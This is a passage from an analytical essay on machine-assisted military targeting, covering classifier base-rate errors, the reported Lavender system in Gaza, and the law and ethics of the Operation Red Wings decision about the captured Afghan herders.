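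Much of what the staff saw was accurate. A man drove a white Corolla and loaded heavy containers into it, but the staff wrongly inferred what the containers held and why he was moving them. A program trained to treat such loading as suspicious could have made the same mistake faster, and its output might have made the staff more confident in their conclusion.

The staff also missed evidence of a child that was visible in the footage before the missile hit, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Finding a child in an image is a detection task, so software could plausibly have warned the staff automatically, which might have given them a reason to hold fire. Software probably would not have helped them identify the water.

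### Why most flags can be wrong

If fighters are rare, even a classifier that performs well in tests can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a population of 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, a classifier that flags 90% of fighters and 5% of civilians would flag 90 fighters and 495 civilians. Only about 15% of the people flagged would be fighters.

| Share of civilians cleared | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
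|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

The share of flags that are right is *sb* / (*sb* + *e*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of fighters in the population (the base rate), *s* is the share of fighters the classifier finds, and *e* is the share of civilians it wrongly flags. When *b* is small, *e* matters most. Finding all 100 fighters instead of 90 would raise the figure in the table's top row only from 15% to 17%.

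A seller could truthfully describe the classifier in the top row as 95% accurate, since it labels 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly. A program that called everyone a civilian would be 99% accurate but would never find a fighter. A commander can therefore learn very little from a single accuracy figure about whether a flagged person is a fighter.

Soldiers, however, do not scan whole populations. They look at people they already have some reason to suspect, such as men near a rocket launcher, and fighters make up a much larger share of that group. If half of 100 such men are fighters, the same classifier flags 45 fighters and two or three civilians, so about 95% of its flags are right.

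Nobody could have said which base rate to use for the herders. Ahmad Shah had fewer than 20 men, so fighters were very rare among the adults of the two valleys. They may have been more common among men on that mountain, close to his base, and perhaps more common still among people who walked straight into a hidden team. Each comparison group gives a different probability that the three herders were fighters, and no sensor reading shows which group is the right one.

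### Too few labels, and what changes between valleys

Engineers need labelled examples both to train a classifier and to measure how often it is wrong. Visible things are easy to label, because anyone can look at an image and mark a car. VisDrone, a widely used public collection of drone images from Chinese cities, labels pedestrians, cars and bicycles. Nobody can assign a label such as "fighter" by looking at an image, so it has to come from captured documents, intercepted calls, informers or confessions, all of which cover some kinds of people better than others.

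Confirmed examples of civilians are also scarce, because intelligence services keep files on suspects. Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which an Israeli officer described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that works around this shortage. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which programmers give an algorithm a list of known fighters and a much larger set of people whose status is unknown. The algorithm then scores everyone in the larger set by how closely they resemble the people on the list.

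Estimating the probability that someone is a fighter from his resemblance to known fighters requires a further assumption, usually that the known fighters are a random sample of all fighters. In that case, the chance that someone with certain traits is a known fighter equals the chance that he is a fighter multiplied by *k*, the share of all fighters who are known. If *k* is one fifth and people with those traits have a 10% chance of being known fighters, they have a 50% chance of being fighters. An analyst who wrongly believed that *k* was one tenth would calculate 100%.

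Intelligence files cover some members of a group better than others. An Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked the junior Hamas members it now wanted to find. The known cases therefore probably leaned towards senior men, whose phones and contacts may look quite different from those of junior members.

Testing a classifier is harder than training it. To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 1,000, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 confirmed civilians without any false flags. Those civilians would also have to live like the people the system will be used on. Confirming the status of 3,000 villagers during an insurgency would itself be a large intelligence operation.

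Test results from one valley are also a poor guide to the next. Suppose the classifier that clears 99% of civilians is moved from a valley with 100 fighters among 10,000 adults to one with 20 fighters among 10,000. It now flags 18 fighters and about 100 civilians, so the share of correct flags falls from 48% to 15%, even though the software is the same.

Customs differ too. If men in the second valley carry rifles to guard timber, or change phones because one network has failed, the classifier will also clear fewer civilians than before, and the two effects multiply.

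War can change how civilians behave, which can make a sign of militancy less useful. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists frequent changes of phone or address as possible signs of militancy. On 13 October 2023, the Israeli military ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza. Once so many civilians were displaced, a change of address was no longer a useful clue.

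### Lavender

Lavender is the best-known system reported to score a whole population, and most public information about it comes from anonymous sources. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said it flagged 37,000 people at its peak.

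The sources said that staff checked a random sample of several hundred flags by hand and judged 90% of them right. They said the staff received approval to rely on the system about two weeks into the war. One officer said he then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. This check could catch a woman flagged by mistake but could not show that a man was a civilian.

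If 10% of the flags were wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged were not militants. That is roughly one in 600 of Gaza's non-militant residents. Lavender would therefore have listed thousands of people by mistake even while correctly leaving more than 99.8% of non-militants off its list, which is excellent by the standards of the base-rate example.

The real error may have been larger. The checkers reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs ministries and a police force, and affiliation does not make someone a lawful target. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition of affiliation, they would have counted some civilians as correctly flagged.

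The 90% figure also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. An officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", which added police officers and civil defence staff to the targets. *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) argues that the threshold varied with the supply of aircraft and bombs. If so, it was not a fixed standard of certainty, because the number of available bombs does not affect whether a man is a fighter.

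The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It first told The Guardian that it used no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement, the IDF (2024) named Lavender and said that an analyst must identify each target, an authorised officer must approve it, and nobody may rely on the database alone.

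Some of this is now fairly well established. The IDF acknowledges that Lavender exists and holds data on suspected militants. The Unit 8200 presentation shows that the military used a tool in Gaza in 2021 that scored people by their resemblance to known militants. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the IDF's first denial, unless the tool was separate from Lavender and the military had stopped using it.

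How officers used the scores is much less certain. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The IDF's rules require independent checks, but they are weak evidence of what officers did under pressure in October 2023. The anonymous officers are better placed to describe what happened, although outsiders cannot verify who they are.

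The documentary *NAZA*, which opened in Venice in September 2026, added new claims but little independent confirmation. One of its 24 anonymous interviewees says Lavender had a 15% margin of error and linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film offers no second source for its claim that a strike killed an elderly woman after a mistaken flag. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes that the film's co-director, Yuval Abraham, also wrote much of the earlier reporting.

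The IDF responded that the interviewees knew only the early, intelligence stages of targeting, according to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*. Planners, lawyers and commanders can reject a strike at later stages. This would answer the criticism only if those stages checked the target's identity again. The only step that one of +972 Magazine's sources mentioned after his own check was an estimate of harm to bystanders, which assumes the target was labeled correctly.

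Records of the dead could establish the error rate only if someone independently investigated each person. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish state broadcaster's summary of later +972 reporting, repeats the claim that whenever the military killed someone the system had flagged, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true, the records would match the system's labels whether or not the labels were right. The IDF says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents, including some that killed civilians unintentionally.

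### The case for machine perception

The case for using machines to identify targets starts from how badly people do it. In *Warriors and War Algorithms*, Thorne (2020), a US Air Force officer, argues that software can help troops identify targets and foresee harm to civilians. He cites Lucas Kunce, a Marine veteran whose team killed a civilian holding a shoe because they thought he was throwing a grenade. Kunce also described a Marine who shot a young girl in a car that his unit had mistaken for a car bomb.

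A camera with good software might have recognised the shoe, because shoes and grenades look different and engineers can collect as many pictures of both as they like. Software also does not tire during a long watch, and it can compare ordinary video with heat images and radio signals. Nor does it act out of grief or revenge. One officer who used Lavender told +972 Magazine that he trusted it more than a grieving soldier for this reason, though he added that the machine's coldness "made it easier" to kill.

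Longer observation is the most promising of these advantages, because weak evidence can accumulate. Where one adult in 100 is a fighter, an observer needs evidence about 900 times as common among fighters as among civilians to be 90% sure that a given adult is a fighter. If each day of watching supplied new evidence twice as common among fighters as among civilians, ten days would be enough, since ten doublings give a factor of 1,024.

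Watching someone for more days helps only if each day's evidence is independent of the rest. A herder who sits on the same ridge every morning because the grass is good there looks no more like a lookout on the tenth day than on the first. Ten days of video, which the SEALs did not have, would help if they showed something new, such as a visit to the militia's base or a full day of ordinary work.

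Recognising a particular person is easier than recognising a fighter. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has funded work on identifying people from drones and at long range by their face, gait and body shape. Such a system compares a person with pictures already on file. It might have helped the Marines find Ahmad Shah if they had good images of him, but it would have had no pictures to compare with the three unknown herders.

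Recent evidence from the field is mostly about the number of detections. Woodcock and Rehak cite a figure from Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, of 850,000 targets detected in real time in Gaza and Lebanon between October 2023 and the end of 2025. The figure does not support their suggestion that the military may have targeted half the population or more, because a system can detect the same person or vehicle many times and a detection is not an attack. It does show that detection now works at enormous scale, but it comes from a seller and includes no error rate.

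In February 2026, American forces bombed a school in Iran and killed nearly 200 adults and children. Cullen (2026), in *Rules of engagement*, thinks the targeting may have worked as intended, with commanders accepting a high risk to civilians to hit an important target. She also notes reports that the intelligence databases may have been out of date. If they were, clearer images of the building would not have corrected the record by themselves, but footage of children arriving could have prompted someone to check it.

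## What the law permits: killing, holding or releasing

The SEALs already had all three herders under guard when they discussed what to do with them. Soldiers who are considering firing at a distant figure have to know whether he is a fighter. Once they have captured him, the law of war forbids killing him either way, so a classifier's errors have no bearing on whether they may kill him. The errors matter more to the choice between holding and releasing him, since a team has better reason to hold a militia's scout than a herder looking for pasture.

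### Killing people under a team's control

Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions covers this situation. As printed in *Article 3 Common to the Four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016), it protects everyone who takes no active part in the hostilities, including fighters put out of action by wounds, detention or any other cause. It bans "murder of all kinds" at any time and in any place, with no exception for small units, secret missions or teams that cannot keep prisoners. It also bans executions without the judgment of a regular court, so even proof that one of the herders was a militia scout would have been a reason to arrest him, not to shoot him.

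Case Matrix Network, an organisation that supports the prosecution of war crimes, explains that in wars between states this kind of protection starts as soon as a person falls into the enemy's power, even if his captors have not yet registered him or brought him to a camp. A captured soldier loses this protection if he attacks his guards or tries to escape. A herder who ran would no longer have been a captive, but he would still have been a civilian.

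*Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, confirms that murder in breach of common Article 3 is a war crime. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which Afghanistan joined in 2003, and the US War Crimes Act both list it as one.

The American government read the law more narrowly in June 2005. President George W. Bush had decided in February 2002 that common Article 3 did not cover Taliban or al-Qaeda detainees, and the Supreme Court did not reject his reading for the conflict with al-Qaeda until 2006, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*. Even under that reading, the SEALs could not lawfully have killed the herders. Bush's order still required humane treatment, and Article 118 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members, makes murder a crime in any type of conflict.

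The U.S. Army's 1956 land warfare manual, *FM 27-10*, was still in force in 2005 and addressed the SEALs' dilemma almost exactly. Paragraph 85 forbade a commander to kill prisoners for slowing his movement, needing a large guard, eating his supplies or seeming certain to regain their freedom when their own side advanced. It also forbade killing them "on grounds of self-preservation, even in the case of airborne or commando operations", allowing only that such operations might require strict supervision and restraint of the prisoners.

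The paragraph comes from an Army manual, not a Navy one, and is in a section on prisoners of war, who are mostly captured members of a state's armed forces. The herders were not prisoners of war, but it would be strange if a team had to spare a captured enemy soldier, who would fight again if he escaped, but was allowed to kill an unarmed boy. Common Article 3 protected the herders anyway. The paragraph is useful mainly as evidence that American military lawyers had considered and rejected the argument from self-preservation half a century earlier.

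American rules were once more permissive. The Lieber Code, the orders on the conduct of war that Abraham Lincoln approved in 1863, let a commander "in great straits" order his men to take no prisoners if his own force could not survive with them. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibited such orders, and paragraph 85 prohibited killing prisoners already in a unit's hands, even to save the unit.

*The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Land Warfare* (2019), by the U.S. Army and Marine Corps, replaced the 1956 manual and dropped paragraph 85's phrase about airborne and commando operations. The new text is shorter but no weaker. It forbids commanders to execute prisoners of war to preserve their unit or help it move, and states that the law allows no exception to the ban on murdering them "for any reason". The handbook's list of basic rules for soldiers extends the ban to "other detainees", which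 would include the herders.

### Military necessity and proportionality

Military necessity allows the measures that an army needs to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, provided the law of war does not forbid them. States weighed military needs against humanity when they wrote the rules, so a commander cannot invoke those needs to escape a specific ban. The U.S. Army's *Law of War Workshop Deskbook* cites the Hague rule that limits on the means of injuring an enemy remain binding "in a case of necessity". In the Hostages case of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg went further and held that armies must obey the rules even if they lose a battle or the war as a result.

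Proportionality looks more promising as a defence, because it weighs civilian lives against military gain. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps tell commanders to refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. To apply this rule, a commander identifies a lawful target, estimates the harm to civilians nearby, and then compares that harm with what the attack would gain. If the SEALs had seen Ahmad Shah standing beside three herders, an officer considering an air strike would have gone through these steps, and might lawfully have ordered it even though he expected the herders to die.

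Only the herders were present, so there was no lawful target and the comparison did not apply. Their deaths would have been the purpose of the shooting, not a side effect. The handbook lets commanders consider the risk to their own troops when civilians and military forces are mixed. That risk can affect how or whether they attack a lawful target, but it cannot make a civilian a lawful target.

The law would not permit killing the herders however likely their release was to lead to the SEALs' deaths, but software that ranked options by expected deaths could easily recommend it. Suppose a program assumed that killing the herders would cause three deaths and that releasing them would cause either no deaths or the deaths of all four SEALs. It would recommend killing the herders once it put the chance of losing the team above 75%, because four times 0.75 is three.

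### What holding the herders would have required

Holding the herders was probably lawful, although the legal basis for detention in an irregular conflict is disputed. Common Article 3 and Protocol II govern how a party treats detainees but do not specify whom it may detain or why. The ICRC thinks the law of war contains an inherent power to detain in such conflicts, but that the grounds and procedures need a further legal basis. The English High Court found no such power in 2014, in the case of Serdar Mohammed, an Afghan whom British forces had held for more than three months. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court found authority for detention in United Nations Security Council resolutions and did not decide whether the law of war also provides it.

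The US government has fewer doubts. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court held that Congress's authorisation to use force in Afghanistan included the power to detain enemy fighters. The US Army and Marine Corps likewise refer to a generally recognised authority to detain "certain persons" without charge. Neither settles whether troops may detain a herder who has merely seen a patrol. In international wars, civilians may usually be held without trial only if security makes it absolutely necessary. Holding a herder for a few hours to protect a hidden team would plausibly meet that standard, and American troops were operating with the Afghan government's consent.

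A captor's duties were harder to meet than the standard for detention. Under the 2019 handbook, American troops must give detainees adequate food, water, shelter and clothing, provide medical care where practicable, protect them from the climate and the fighting, and move them away from the point of capture as soon as practicable. Troops may tie a detainee's hands. The handbook's list of duties is more detailed than anything in common Article 3, but humane treatment would have required the essentials in 2005 too.

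Four men on a mountainside at about 10,000 feet would have had to carry out these duties for three people, one of them a boy. Even one guard would have taken up a quarter of the team. *A US perspective on special operations and the law of armed conflict* (Coble and Tramazzo, 2024) describes special operations teams as typically small, lightly armed and quick to withdraw. Prisoners would have slowed this team down. Tying the herders up and leaving them would have freed the guard, but if the SEALs had hidden them and then died, perhaps nobody would have found them. If the team foresaw that the herders could die this way and did nothing to prevent it, it could hardly claim to have treated them humanely.

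*Facing the "Lone Survivor" Dilemma*, from the military news site SOFREP, describes handcuffs that open by themselves at a preset time, for use on civilians who discover a hidden team. Frank Butler, a doctor and retired SEAL, mentioned the idea in a 2000 article proposing a simulator to train SEAL commanders, which included such a discovery as one of its scenarios. He later patented a version of the handcuffs. Military units have barely used it, according to SOFREP's writer, who disclosed that he had helped to market it.

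Handcuffs that opened on a timer would have let the SEALs hold the herders without staying to release them. The team could have set a delay long enough to reach another position and short enough for the herders to get home before night. It would still have had to leave them with water and keep them from falling or choking. Even so, the handcuffs would have addressed the SEALs' problem more directly than software that tried to judge who the herders were.

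### Releasing captives who cannot be evacuated

Article 41(3) of Protocol I covers people entitled to prisoner-of-war protection who are captured under "unusual conditions of combat" that prevent their captors from evacuating them in the normal way. The captors must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. The negotiators had in mind long-distance patrols that lacked the means to bring prisoners back, which is very close to the SEALs' situation.

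The article does not cover civilians such as the herders, and it did not bind the SEALs because the United States is not a party to Protocol I. The treaty requires release, while the U.S. Army and Marine Corps only permit it, on condition that the captors take feasible precautions for the prisoners' safety. The American rule would let a patrol keep its prisoners nearby if it could protect them.

By analogy, though, the article supports a strong argument for releasing the herders. It obliges a patrol to free enemy soldiers who can report its position and rejoin the fight the same day. If states accepted that danger from captured soldiers, they can hardly have meant patrols to treat unarmed civilians more harshly. Under Protocol II, anyone who decides to release detainees must also take the measures necessary for their safety. That rule did not bind the SEALs either, but under the 2019 handbook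 troops are to apply the principles of the article that contains it.

Lawyers have published little about how these rules apply to small teams. Coble and Tramazzo found that only a handful of scholars had publicly examined how the law of war governs special operations. The analogy with Article 41(3) is therefore a reasonable argument but not an established rule.

The law allowed the SEALs to release the herders and then abandon the mission, and to ask for a helicopter if they could get a call through. In the memoir's version, which SOFREP quotes, Murphy listed two ways of killing the herders and a third option, which was to turn them loose and then "get the hell out". An American special forces team in Iraq abandoned its mission in 1991 after releasing a civilian who had found the team.

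The SEALs could also have walked the herders some distance away before releasing them, which would have delayed any report without leaving anyone tied up. The SEALs would have needed a security reason for taking the herders with them and would have had to avoid exposing them to unnecessary danger. The second condition would have been hard to meet if the team expected an attack.

### The moral case for killing the herders

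Luttrell later wished that the team had killed the herders. Cole quotes his memoir as calling this "the imperative military decision". The argument for it is serious. A team leader sends his men into danger, and they obey because they trust him not to waste their lives. He owes them more than he owes strangers. If he believes that releasing three strangers will probably get his men killed, he appears to betray that trust to keep his own conscience clean. A ban on killing captives also gives an enemy a reason to use unarmed scouts, since he knows that American patrols will release them. A defender of killing the herders can also compare the 19 Americans who died with the three Afghans the team released.

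The total of 19 American deaths is the wrong basis for judging the team's decision, because 16 of those men died in the rescue attempt, which nobody on the mountain that morning could have predicted. As far as the SEALs knew, they were weighing the certain deaths of three herders against a risk to their own four lives.

The philosopher Michael Sandel discusses the case in *Justice* (2009), alongside the trolley problem. In one version of that problem, a bystander can save five workers from a runaway trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people think it would be wrong to push him. Sandel points out that killing the herders would look more defensible if they were Taliban sympathisers than if they were neutral. He compares this to learning that the man on the bridge had sabotaged the trolley's brakes. He then imagines that the SEALs know the herders mean them no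 harm, but also know that the Taliban will torture the herders until they reveal the team's position. Killing the herders would still protect the team, but Sandel finds it much harder to justify.

Sandel's variations separate the danger that people pose from their responsibility for it. The herders in his last example are just as dangerous as informers but have done nothing wrong. If responsibility matters, Murphy needed to know what the herders intended, but he did not know. The law protects captives whatever they intend, so soldiers do not have to judge a stranger's loyalties before deciding whether to kill him. It may also protect some people who morally deserve it less.

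Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped most later debate on the subject, argues that soldiers must try to reduce the danger their attacks pose to civilians, even at some risk to themselves, and not merely avoid intending to kill them. Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, disagreed in 2005, arguing that soldiers are citizens in uniform and that a state should not put their lives below those of foreign civilians who live among terrorists in territory it does not control. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 that an army should take as much care around enemy civilians as it would if they were its own citizens.

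That dispute is about civilians who die as a side effect of an attack on someone else. Kasher and Yadlin do not defend killing civilians deliberately, and they give the lives of uninvolved foreigners under a state's effective control priority over those of its own soldiers. They were thinking mainly of control over territory, but the herders were fully under the SEALs' control. So even a well-known argument for giving soldiers' lives more weight does not support killing the herders. Walzer and Margalit's test leads to the same conclusion, because few people would accept that the SEALs could shoot three American hikers who had stumbled on them and seemed likely to report them.

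A soldier's duty to his comrades mainly concerns what he should risk or give up himself. A father owes more to his own child than to a stranger's, but he still may not kill the stranger's child to get his own a transplant. Eric Seitz, a defence lawyer who had handled hundreds of military cases, told Cole that the SEALs would have faced charges for killing the herders, "and they should have". He said that if protecting oneself in an unclear situation justified killing, troops could shoot any prisoner they took in the middle of a battle.

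The concern about unarmed scouts is stronger, because the ban does give an unscrupulous enemy an advantage. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* explains that US policy is to obey the law of war even when the enemy breaks it. If patrols were allowed to kill civilians who found them, every herder who came across a patrol would also have reason to fear for his life, and so to run and fetch armed men. Villagers whose relatives had died this way would have had less reason to shelter Luttrell.

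A critic could object that no rule should hold whatever the stakes. Walzer himself allows an exception, which he calls supreme emergency, when a whole political community faces imminent destruction of the worst kind. The deaths of four soldiers, or of 19, fall far short of that. The moral case for the ban therefore does not depend on showing that release was safe, and Murphy could have been right to let the herders go even if he believed it would probably cost him his life.

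### How courts-martial have treated the killing of captives

American military courts have convicted soldiers of murdering detainees even when the soldiers may have killed to protect their own men. *To Take Care of Them* (Furner, 2013) examines the case of Army First Sergeant John Hatley, the senior enlisted soldier in his company. In the spring of 2007, Hatley and several subordinates killed four unarmed detainees beside a canal in Baghdad. One of the subordinates, Joseph Mayo, testified that Hatley had asked him how he felt about "taking care of" the detainees, and that he took this to mean killing them.

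Hatley's court-martial sat in Vilseck, Germany, from 13 to 15 April 2009. The military jury took a little over three hours to find him guilty of premeditated murder, and he received a life sentence. Hatley told the court that his soldiers were like his sons and that he would do anything to protect them. Furner, an Army chaplain, asks whether the detainees could have counted as an imminent threat just because they were in the area, and whether that justified Hatley acting first. Furner admits that he struggled to see Hatley as simply a murderer.

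The detainees were suspected insurgents, so Hatley had more reason than the SEALs to think his captives were enemies. His conviction shows that devotion to one's soldiers does not excuse killing detainees. But Hatley was not cut off on a mountain, the Army had a holding area for detainees, and court-martial panels give no reasons for their verdicts, so it is unclear how a panel would treat an isolated team that expected to die.

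A killing south of Baghdad, also in the spring of 2007, is closer to Red Wings. According to SOFREP, an Iraqi civilian came upon an Army sniper team, which took him prisoner, and the team's leader ordered a soldier to shoot him. A court-martial convicted the soldier who fired, Sergeant Evan Vela, of unpremeditated murder and sentenced him to ten years. SOFREP says the leader, Staff Sergeant Michael Hensley, was the one convicted, but a separate court-martial acquitted him of murder. The law was clear enough to convict Vela even though he was following an order, but the two verdicts are hard to reconcile as a matter of justice.

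The SEALs would have had few defences. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, duress can excuse many crimes but not the killing of an innocent person. Self-defence requires a reasonable fear of imminent death or serious injury, and the herders were sitting unarmed in front of four men with rifles. Lieutenant Michael Behenna claimed self-defence after shooting Ali Mansur, a naked and unarmed Iraqi detainee he was interrogating without authority. The military's highest appeals court ruled in 2012 that Behenna had lost the right to self-defence by threatening Mansur with a loaded pistol.

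Punishment has been less consistent than the law. TRT World's *Trump pardons US soldier who killed unarmed Iraqi man* reports that Behenna's 25-year sentence fell to 15 years and that he left prison in 2014. President Donald Trump later pardoned him. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch, in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement*, accused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of deliberately weakening the safeguards meant to ensure that troops obey the law of war, partly by removing senior military lawyers. Killing a captive is still unlawful, but the pardon and the dismissals may lead soldiers to expect less punishment for it.

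### Which of these rules a machine could follow

A designer could program the ban on killing captives into a machine as a fixed rule, for example that it must never fire at a person in custody or recommend killing one. To follow the rule, the machine wouldn't have to estimate how likely the person is to be a fighter, or weigh the harm of wrongly killing them against the harm of wrongly sparing them. The rule would stop a program that counts expected deaths from choosing to kill captives, however high its estimate of the chance that they would alert the enemy.

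The machine would still need information about who was in custody. The SEALs knew this and could have entered it into a device they were carrying. A drone overhead might detect only seven people close together, some of them armed. It would need a message from the team or a rule against firing at groups it could not identify. The law lets guards use force against a captive who attacks them. A designer could leave this exception out of the machine's rules, because the law does not require the machine to use such force and the guards could defend themselves.

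Whether a team may hold someone depends on its security reasons and on whether it can keep him alive and unharmed. No fixed rule can settle whether to hold or release him, because the answer can change when the water runs out or a helicopter becomes available. How the team should release him depends on the weather, the hour, the route home, and whether the militia would punish him for having met Americans. Software could track the water and the hours of daylight, but any judgment about what the militia would do to the herders or the team would be a prediction.

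## Predicting what each choice will lead to

The law forbade killing the herders, so Murphy had to choose between holding and releasing them. To choose, he had to estimate whether the herders would tell anyone about the team, whether the news would reach Ahmad Shah's men or only a relative in the village, and how long that would take. He also needed to know whether the militia had already found the team some other way, because if it had, holding the herders would not keep the team hidden.

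Most retellings assume that the herders informed the militia and that the release therefore caused the attack. The evidence for this is surprisingly thin.

### Whether the herders gave the team away

American official texts say that the herders informed on the SEALs, but with different degrees of certainty. Naval Special Warfare Command's *A Summary of the Events That Occurred June 28, 2005* (2006) states as fact that sympathisers saw the SEALs and "immediately reported their presence and location to the Taliban". The citation for Murphy's Medal of Honor is just as definite. The U.S. Navy's *Lieutenant Michael P. Murphy* (2020) reprints that citation with two more cautious texts. One says that local people "presumably" reported the team, and the other that "it is believed" the herders did. The Department of War's *Medal of Honor Monday* also presents it as a belief. None of these texts mentions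 a witness, an intercepted call or a prisoner's statement supporting the claim.

In *Operation RED WINGS What really happened?*, Darack (2011) is more cautious and does not claim that the herders sent Shah's men. He interviewed the Marine battalion's intelligence officer, among others.

Luttrell blames the herders in his memoir, cursing them when he sees armed men on the slope above. Although he was there, nobody on the team saw whom the herders met after they left, so he inferred their role from the attack, as everyone else has done since.

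Mohammad Gulab, who sheltered Luttrell, told Newsweek a different story. He said the militants, like many other people in the area, heard the helicopter drop the team off. The next morning they searched for the SEALs' distinctive footprints and found the team still deciding what to do with the herders. They waited until the herders had gone, and then for a good moment to attack. If Gulab is right, releasing the herders did not cause the attack, and holding them might have put three more people in the line of fire.

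Gulab heard about the deliberation from other villagers, who may not have seen it either. Newsday's *A SEAL's life in a herder's hands* reports that he heard gunfire and shouting the day before he found Luttrell, but he could not have learned from that how the militia had found the team. Newsweek's reporter noticed some inconsistencies in his account, and Gulab admitted that he had forgotten parts of it. Patrick Robinson, who wrote books with both Luttrell and Gulab, said Gulab had agreed with about 90% of Luttrell's version.

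Tony Buzbee, the lawyer who vouched for the memoir, suggested that "handlers" in Afghanistan were manipulating Gulab for money, which Gulab denies. Luttrell and Gulab had fallen out over money by then, which is a reason to treat Gulab's story with care. But the dispute is not evidence about the footprints, and Newsweek quotes nothing from Buzbee about how the militia found the team. Luttrell's version has an appeal too, since a team that died because it spared civilians looks better than one the enemy tracked from its landing. It also reflects badly on him, though, because he blames himself for the release.

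The helicopter is the best-supported part of Gulab's account. It had to hover near a populated area while the SEALs slid down a rope. An Army airman on the mission told Coffee or Die Magazine that as he approached, he saw lights dotting the mountains through his night-vision goggles, where he would not have expected to see much. People were evidently living or camping nearby, and some probably heard the aircraft. But a second helicopter made decoy drops that night, so no one could have known exactly where the team was from the noise alone.

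Pavliuk (2026), in *Marcus Luttrell's Interpretation of the Events of Operation "Red Wings"*, reasonably concludes that the claim about the herders informing "has not been substantiated". But he states as fact that the militants had heard the helicopter and were preparing an ambush. He relies on the same Newsweek article for this, and the lack of proof that the herders informed does not prove his account.

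The timing does not establish whether the herders informed the militia. On Darack's figures, informing would have been difficult. Within about an hour, the SEALs had to question and release the herders, the herders had to reach the militia, and eight to ten men had to carry a machine gun and rocket-propelled grenades to a position above the team. Informing would have been much easier on Luttrell's figures, which leave more than an hour and a half after the release. The herders could also have run into militiamen who were already looking for the team, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

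| How the militia found the team | What holding the herders would have changed |
|---|---|
| The herders told militiamen who knew nothing | It would probably have prevented or delayed the attack |
| Militiamen followed the footprints by themselves | Nothing, except that the herders would have been in the fight |
| Militiamen were already searching, and the herders told them where to look | It might have gained some time |

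The herders and Shah's men would know which of these happened, but Shah died in a shootout in Pakistan in 2008. Both the usual claim and Gulab's are plausible but unproven.

### How much danger the release added

A forecaster can compare the two choices by estimating the chance that the militia finds the team under each. Let *b* now stand for that chance if the team holds the herders, and *r* for the chance if it releases them. Releasing them raises the chance of being found by *r* − *b*. This increase is 50 percentage points if *b* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.6, but only 5 if *b* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.95.

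It is tempting to read the gap between 50 and 5 as a difference between hostile and friendly herders, but it comes almost entirely from what the militia already knows. Let *m* be the chance that the militia finds the team without any help from the herders, and suppose for now that holding them creates no new danger, so that *b* equals *m*. Let *t* be the chance that the herders, once free, alert a militia that would otherwise have missed the team. Then

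*r* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*t*, and the added risk is (1 − *m*)*t*.

| | Militia probably unaware | Militia probably on the trail |
|---|---|---|
| Found if the team holds the herders (*b*) | 10% | 90% |
| Found if the team releases them (*r*) | 60% | 95% |
| Risk that the release adds | 50 points | 5 points |
| Chance that the herders give the team away (*t*) | 56% | 50% |
| Share of attacks after a release that the release caused | 83% | 5% |

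The herders are about equally likely to talk in both columns. A machine that could read their intentions perfectly would supply *t*, but the team would still not know whether it faced 50 points of extra risk or 5. That depended on what Shah's men were doing that morning, which the herders themselves may not have known.

Holding the herders could also have endangered the team, because stray goats might have attracted attention and relatives might have come looking when the boy did not return. Suppose the militia has a 10% chance of finding the team by itself, and that the goats or a search party would expose the team in half of the remaining cases. Then *b*, the chance of being found while holding the herders, is 55%. If the herders are fairly friendly and the chance that they tell the militia, *t*, is only 20%, then *r*, the chance of being found after releasing them, is 28%. Releasing them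 lowers the risk by 27 percentage points. A friendly herder was quite possible in the Shuryek valley, where villagers refused to hand Luttrell to the militia a day or so later.

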